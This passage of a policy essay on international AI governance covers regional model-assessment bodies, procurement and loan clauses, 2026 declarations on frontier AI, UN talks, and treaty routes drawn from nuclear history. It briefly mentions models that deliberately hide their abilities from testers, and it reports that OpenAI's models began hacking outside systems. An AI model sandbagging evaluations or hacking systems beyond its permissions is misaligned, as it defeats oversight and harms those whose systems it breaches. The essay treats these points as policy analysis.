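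A body that judged 90% of each group correctly would pass about 86% of the time, while one that recognised only half of the dangerous models would pass at most about 5% of the time. The first tests should leave out models that deliberately hide their abilities, because even specialists cannot yet reliably identify them.

**Tender clause.** Public buyers would put the same words into every contract for a model above the treaty's compute threshold:

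> The supplier shall provide a current assessment from a recognised body showing that the model complies with the treaty's red lines. The buyer shall accept an assessment from any recognised body. If the assessment lapses or the body withdraws it, the supplier shall within 90 days obtain a new one or move the buyer to a compliant system at no extra cost.

**Loan condition.** A development bank would add a matching term:

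> The borrower shall spend loan funds on such models only under contracts that contain this clause. If a contract lacks the clause, the bank may refuse to pay for that contract but shall not suspend the rest of the loan. The bank shall pay for any assessment the borrower needs.

Suppose Malawi's health ministry used a World Bank loan to buy an AI assistant for rural clinics. The winning company would send an African regional body the test reports from the American and British institutes. The body would check the methods, repeat a sample of the tests, and test the model in Chichewa, because safeguards that work in English can fail in languages with little training data. Large institutes may never run that Chichewa test, so a regional body could add information as well as save money. Ministries in other countries could rely on its assessment for a year.

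**Loss of status.** Recognition would last three years, because AI changes faster than medicine. A failed blind test, a serious incident the body should have foreseen, or evidence of political interference would trigger a new evaluation within 60 days. An independent panel would recommend whether to remove the body, and the secretariat would publish the reasons. Existing assessments would stay valid for six months unless the secretariat found a specific danger, so clinics would not suddenly lose a working system. Another region's body would take over new cases.

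### Where the scheme could fail

A recognised body might become too close to the companies it assesses, and its mistakes would spread to every country that relied on it. In aviation, for example, American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and regulators elsewhere largely accepted the result. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. European officials then insisted on their own review before they let the model fly again.

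The limit on income from developers would reduce this danger but not remove it, because an AI assessor would probably still hire from the companies it judges and depend on them for access. The secretariat could rerun one assessment in ten, chosen at random, and publish any disagreement.

Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, identify two common failures of certification: an organisation does not do what it is certified as doing, or it does but the scheme still misses its goal. They recommend updating technical criteria as AI changes and emphasising rules that stay useful for longer, such as training for developers. For frontier models, the technical criteria are too important to be secondary, so the secretariat would have to revise the blind tests every year.

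Developers would look for the easiest assessor, because the tender clause makes buyers accept any recognised body. Europe has had this problem with medical devices, whose manufacturers choose among private assessment bodies. A large German body had approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone until inspectors caught it in 2010. The secretariat could assign cases to bodies at random, although a company might then face an assessor far from its customers. The tender clause should also have an exception that lets buyers object, similar to the one in European drug law. That law lets a country contest another's approval if it sees a potential serious risk to public health, and a common committee then examines the dispute.

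A company or its government might challenge the scheme under trade law. Trager and colleagues argue that restrictions on AI trade could survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules allow measures to protect life and health. Judges would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is available. Basing the scheme on international standards would help the defence, since WTO rules on technical barriers favour them.

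Procurement conditions are easier to defend under trade law than import bans. The WTO's main rules against favouring domestic suppliers exempt government purchases, and only about 50 members have joined its separate agreement on procurement. Those members must still avoid unnecessary obstacles to trade and use international standards where they exist. The scheme would be most vulnerable to challenge if a regional body treated local companies more leniently than foreign ones.

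One reason to have regional bodies is cost. Suppose a competent national testing team costs $6 million a year. The African Union's 55 members would spend $330 million a year if each hired its own. A shared body four times the size would cost $24 million, or about $436,000 per country. Rich states or development banks would probably have to pay much of this at first, but funding it should not give them a say in individual findings.

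The burden could still fall on the wrong countries, because a loan condition binds governments that borrow from development banks, not the companies that build frontier models. If developers ignored the scheme, Malawi's clinics would lose a useful tool, while the developers would barely be affected. Lenders should therefore introduce the condition only after enough large buyers, such as the EU's governments, have adopted the tender clause. Until then, lenders could pay for assessments without making loans depend on them.

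Developers might also refuse to give a regional body the access it needs, because an unprotected copy of a frontier model is dangerous and valuable, and a new body may have weak security. In its first years, the body would probably have to send its staff to work inside an established institute, much as Euratom's and the IAEA's inspectors work side by side. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model for free would have no supplier to sign the clause, so it would have to ask for the assessment itself.

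## Will the states that matter agree?

Public buyers could adopt a tender clause without the agreement of the United States or China. A limit on training or release is different, because those two countries host most frontier developers and either could undermine it by staying out. Neither has agreed to negotiate such a limit. But in the second half of 2026, governments and companies issued several joint texts on frontier AI, which give some idea of how far each is prepared to go.

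### What leaders and companies have signed

In mid-September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products, the government would have stepped in (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). On 21 September he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

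The leaders who signed the Call asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

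The third request comes closest to a treaty, but it is only for governments to explore the idea, and the leaders named no thresholds or dates. Signing the Call commits a government to nothing. Any signatory could still act on much of it alone, for example by trying to make testing compulsory for models sold in its own market.

The Finnish-language announcement *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries as signatories at the launch, including the president and prime minister of Finland and the president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number at 21 countries and the Commission. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign,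 and France, Britain, Japan and India were not on the original list.

Eight days after the Call, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
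2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way. The Accord could produce useful evidence about safety, but the outside auditor reports to the company's board, so a regulator or another government might never see the findings. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord creates no new legal requirements, although its signatories accepted that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

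President Macron of France then hosted a meeting that produced a third text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine states and nine companies, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would let smaller countries compare models without running their own tests.

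The Paris text is weaker on incidents. The signatories "recognize the value" of aligning their reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety, which helps run the Global Call for AI Red Lines, said the declaration lacks teeth. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

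The original list for the Call and the Paris Declaration together include 24 states. That is a respectable start for a coalition, but none of the three texts creates a duty that one state could enforce against another.

### The United Nations track

The United Nations has the widest membership, but its mandate is the weakest. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The co-chairs produced a summary, which does not commit participants to anything. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

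Governments in Geneva disagreed about what they were there to discuss. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law, while the joint statement by the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! found that access to AI technology was the one theme likely to produce commitments. Few statements suggested where states could deal with AI as a threat to peace or security.

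A panel of 40 experts advises the Dialogue. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) calls for the panel to write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, so the panel can describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond. A draft of those terms, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), limited both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the panel warned in its first report that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

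A panel without powers can still help lead to a treaty. The UN's climate panel, which has a similar mandate, published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992. What followed is less encouraging, because agreement on the science did not settle who should cut emissions.

The United States objected even to this modest arrangement. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace said her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reported. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour.

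### When does restraint pay?

Some supporters of a treaty argue that holding back on AI would serve each power's own interests, so neither would have to trust the other's goodwill. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, shows when this is true.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States and China each gain 3 points if both hold back. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If both race, each gains 2. Both would lose 100 points in an AI disaster, whoever caused it. The table shows one country's result after subtracting the expected loss from a disaster.

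| What the two countries do | Low danger: 1% chance of disaster if one races, 2% if both do | High danger: 5% if one races, 6% if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 0 |
| This country holds back alone | −1 | −5 |
| Both race | 0 | −4 |

When the danger is low, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 0 instead of −1 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and score 0, although both would have scored 3 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would have to make cheating less attractive. If inspectors had an even chance of catching a cheat, a penalty of more than 2 points would outweigh the 1-point gain from racing alone.

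When the danger is high, each country does best to hold back if its rival does, but to race if its rival races. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-four chance that its rival will too. Inspections could therefore help a great deal even if they were far from perfect.

Whether states agree therefore depends largely on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. Officials who put the chance of disaster near zero can rationally want to race. The calculation also assumes that a disaster is equally likely whichever country races. If American officials trusted their own developers but not China's, they would see little danger in racing alone. Joint research on how models fail might do more to change such views than another declaration.

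The nuclear record partly supports the case for mutual restraint. By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, yet both kept building. In 1972 they froze the number of their long-range missile launchers and strictly limited missile defences. Satellites had made launchers easy to count, so each government could check that the other was complying. Both then put more warheads on each missile, which the agreement did not limit. Developers could respond to a cap on training compute in a similar way, by using their spare chips to run existing models for longer on each problem.

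### Do rivals have to be equals?

Opponents of an early deal with China can point to the same agreements. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and these opponents argue that rivals sign strategic arms treaties only when they are equals. In their view, China is behind in AI and would use the talks to catch up, so Washington should widen its lead before negotiating.

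The history is accurate, and it fits the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT had to wait until each superpower could destroy the other. But the two governments also reached important agreements when their arsenals were far from equal. When they banned most nuclear tests in 1963, the United States had roughly 28,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. When they signed the NPT in 1968, the American stockpile was still about three times as large. Those treaties restricted testing and the spread of weapons but did not limit the size of the two arsenals, so the claim may still hold for limits on arsenals, the hardest kind.

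If a treaty requires the parties to be equals, that is a poor reason to widen the lead, because a bigger gap makes a treaty less likely. The United States had its largest nuclear lead in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, yet the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan and tested its own bomb three years later.

The best precedent for building up first is the INF Treaty. NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe in 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. Four years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban the whole class of missile, and the Soviets destroyed more than twice as many as the Americans. Pressure probably helped, although Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 also mattered. But NATO was catching up, because the Soviet Union already had missiles in place.

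A lead in AI could also be too short to bargain with. Scher and colleagues put the American lead over China at about six months, and a treaty would take longer than that to negotiate. If the lead grew much larger, American officials would have less reason to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

### Would it take a crisis?

A more pessimistic view is that governments will accept real limits only after a disaster, or something close to one. Much of nuclear history supports this. The Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war in October 1962, and the following year they set up a hotline in June and signed the partial test ban in August. The notification convention followed Chernobyl within months, and the Additional Protocol followed the discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

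But a crisis mostly speeds up work that people have already begun. Diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the IAEA had published its guidelines on reporting accidents a year before Chernobyl. A crisis also does not guarantee agreement. The Baruch Plan failed despite the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Fukushima led only to a non-binding declaration on reactor safety.

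Waiting for a crisis would be particularly risky with AI. If a model's weights had already spread, or a rival blamed an accident on sabotage, the damage might be irreversible. Smaller incidents have so far led to modest promises. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the White House Accord as the American government's answer to a series of AI safety failures more worrying than any before it, yet the Accord leaves companies to police themselves. Governments could prepare for a worse incident by drafting reporting rules and testing inspection methods now.

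### Companies and officials

The leading companies don't agree on how much regulation they want. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House Accord and the Paris Declaration, while Google and Meta signed only the Accord. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this as a sign that Sacks considered the job done.

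Amodei set out a tougher plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would legally require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed his earlier call for a slowdown in September, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

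Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. The worry is reasonable, since a large company can afford auditors and lawyers that a small one cannot. But a compulsory wait would also slow the leading companies, and a high spending or compute threshold would exempt most start-ups. Amodei's motives matter less than what the law requires. Congress could adopt the safeguards and reject any part that mainly protects incumbents.

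Sacks has resisted stricter rules before. A consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* named him among those whose objections delayed the draft executive order in May, before officials shortened its review period. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance has also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

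The companies' conduct weakens the case for letting them regulate themselves. On the day the companies signed the Accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion. According to Basu, it warned investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a company may sincerely want limits but be unable to slow down alone, which is a good argument for rules that also bind its competitors.

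The views of American companies and officials matter because a treaty would normally need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and would need an American statute to bind developers. In 1996 President Clinton was the first leader to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the Senate rejected it three years later by 51 votes to 48.

China's government speaks more warmly about international institutions. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, and Xi Jinping has called for closer coordination with the United States on safety. But neither the proposal nor the call required China to accept outside checks on its developers. Nuclear history suggests that China's response to inspection will show how committed it is, and American officials have not yet made an offer that would test this.

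### What would everyone else gain?

Most states have no frontier laboratory to restrain, so they would give up little by joining and could gain a good deal. They would hear about incidents sooner, as Australia should have after the Medicare breach, and get test results they could not produce themselves. Under the Paris Declaration, governments recognise that the law should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders. A treaty could make this a binding duty and give victims a route to compensation.

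Many governments want access to AI at least as much as they want safety. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that governments at the Geneva Dialogue called for more investment in computing power, data and skills. Developing countries won a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology in the NPT, and they would probably want a similar promise in an AI treaty, preferably with amounts and dates. A treaty that offered them only warnings and restrictions would look like a way for rich countries to protect their lead.

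According to Uppsala University, mid-sized economies can adopt foreign AI and depend on the states that control it, or use less of it and risk falling behind. They could also pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models. A treaty that guaranteed the supply of foreign AI would make dependence safer. A joint laboratory would give these countries more bargaining power but also add another frontier developer for the treaty to control.

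Some of them already have leverage. The Netherlands, home of ASML, signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration. Japan, which makes other essential equipment and materials for chip factories, signed the Declaration. If these governments linked their exports to treaty membership, Washington and Beijing would have to take notice. They would also risk American or Chinese retaliation, so they are more likely to act as a group.

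### Three routes to a treaty

**The United States and China could make a deal first.** It would cover most frontier development and need only two signatures. After years of talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the partial test ban in under two weeks in July 1963, and more than 120 countries eventually joined. China, which had no part in the talks, refused to sign and tested its first bomb in 1964. An AI deal between two governments could provoke the same resentment in India or Europe. The incident channel agreed in September is the obvious place to begin.

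The signatories of the Call and the Paris Declaration could agree on incident reporting and shared testing without waiting for the United States or China. Some are already working in smaller groups. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to cooperate on AI security and international governance, among other subjects.

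A coalition can achieve only a limited amount without the states that have the technology. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has been in force since 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Members may also leave when a rival stays outside. Finland, Estonia and Latvia all signed the AI Call, but they left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines around the end of 2025 because they feared Russia, which never joined it. An AI coalition would have more influence over outsiders than the nuclear ban does, because its members buy AI services and make some of the equipment used to provide them. It would be much better at spreading information and common tests than at capping training runs.

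**A United Nations convention.** Poorer countries would have the most say in this route, and a treaty they helped to write would be easier to defend as fair. It would also be the slowest route. Negotiations on the comprehensive nuclear test ban began in 1994, and India blocked the final text in Geneva two years later. Supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force because all 44 states on a fixed list must ratify it. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have either not ratified it or withdrawn their ratification.

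The NPT combined two of these routes. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, and states without nuclear weapons then won stronger commitments on peaceful technology and disarmament. France and China still did not join until 1992.

A similar combination looks most realistic for AI, but the coalition should move first because it can start now. It could agree on a common incident form, exchange test results and fund regional assessors, while American and Chinese officials worked on the channel between them and on joint verification research. If the two powers later agreed on limits, a UN conference could open the text to all countries and negotiate what the others would receive in return.

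The rules for entry into force should reflect this order. Reporting duties could start once perhaps 20 states had ratified, since each new member would make the warnings more useful. A cap on training should wait until both the United States and China had ratified, because neither would accept a cap unless it also bound the other.
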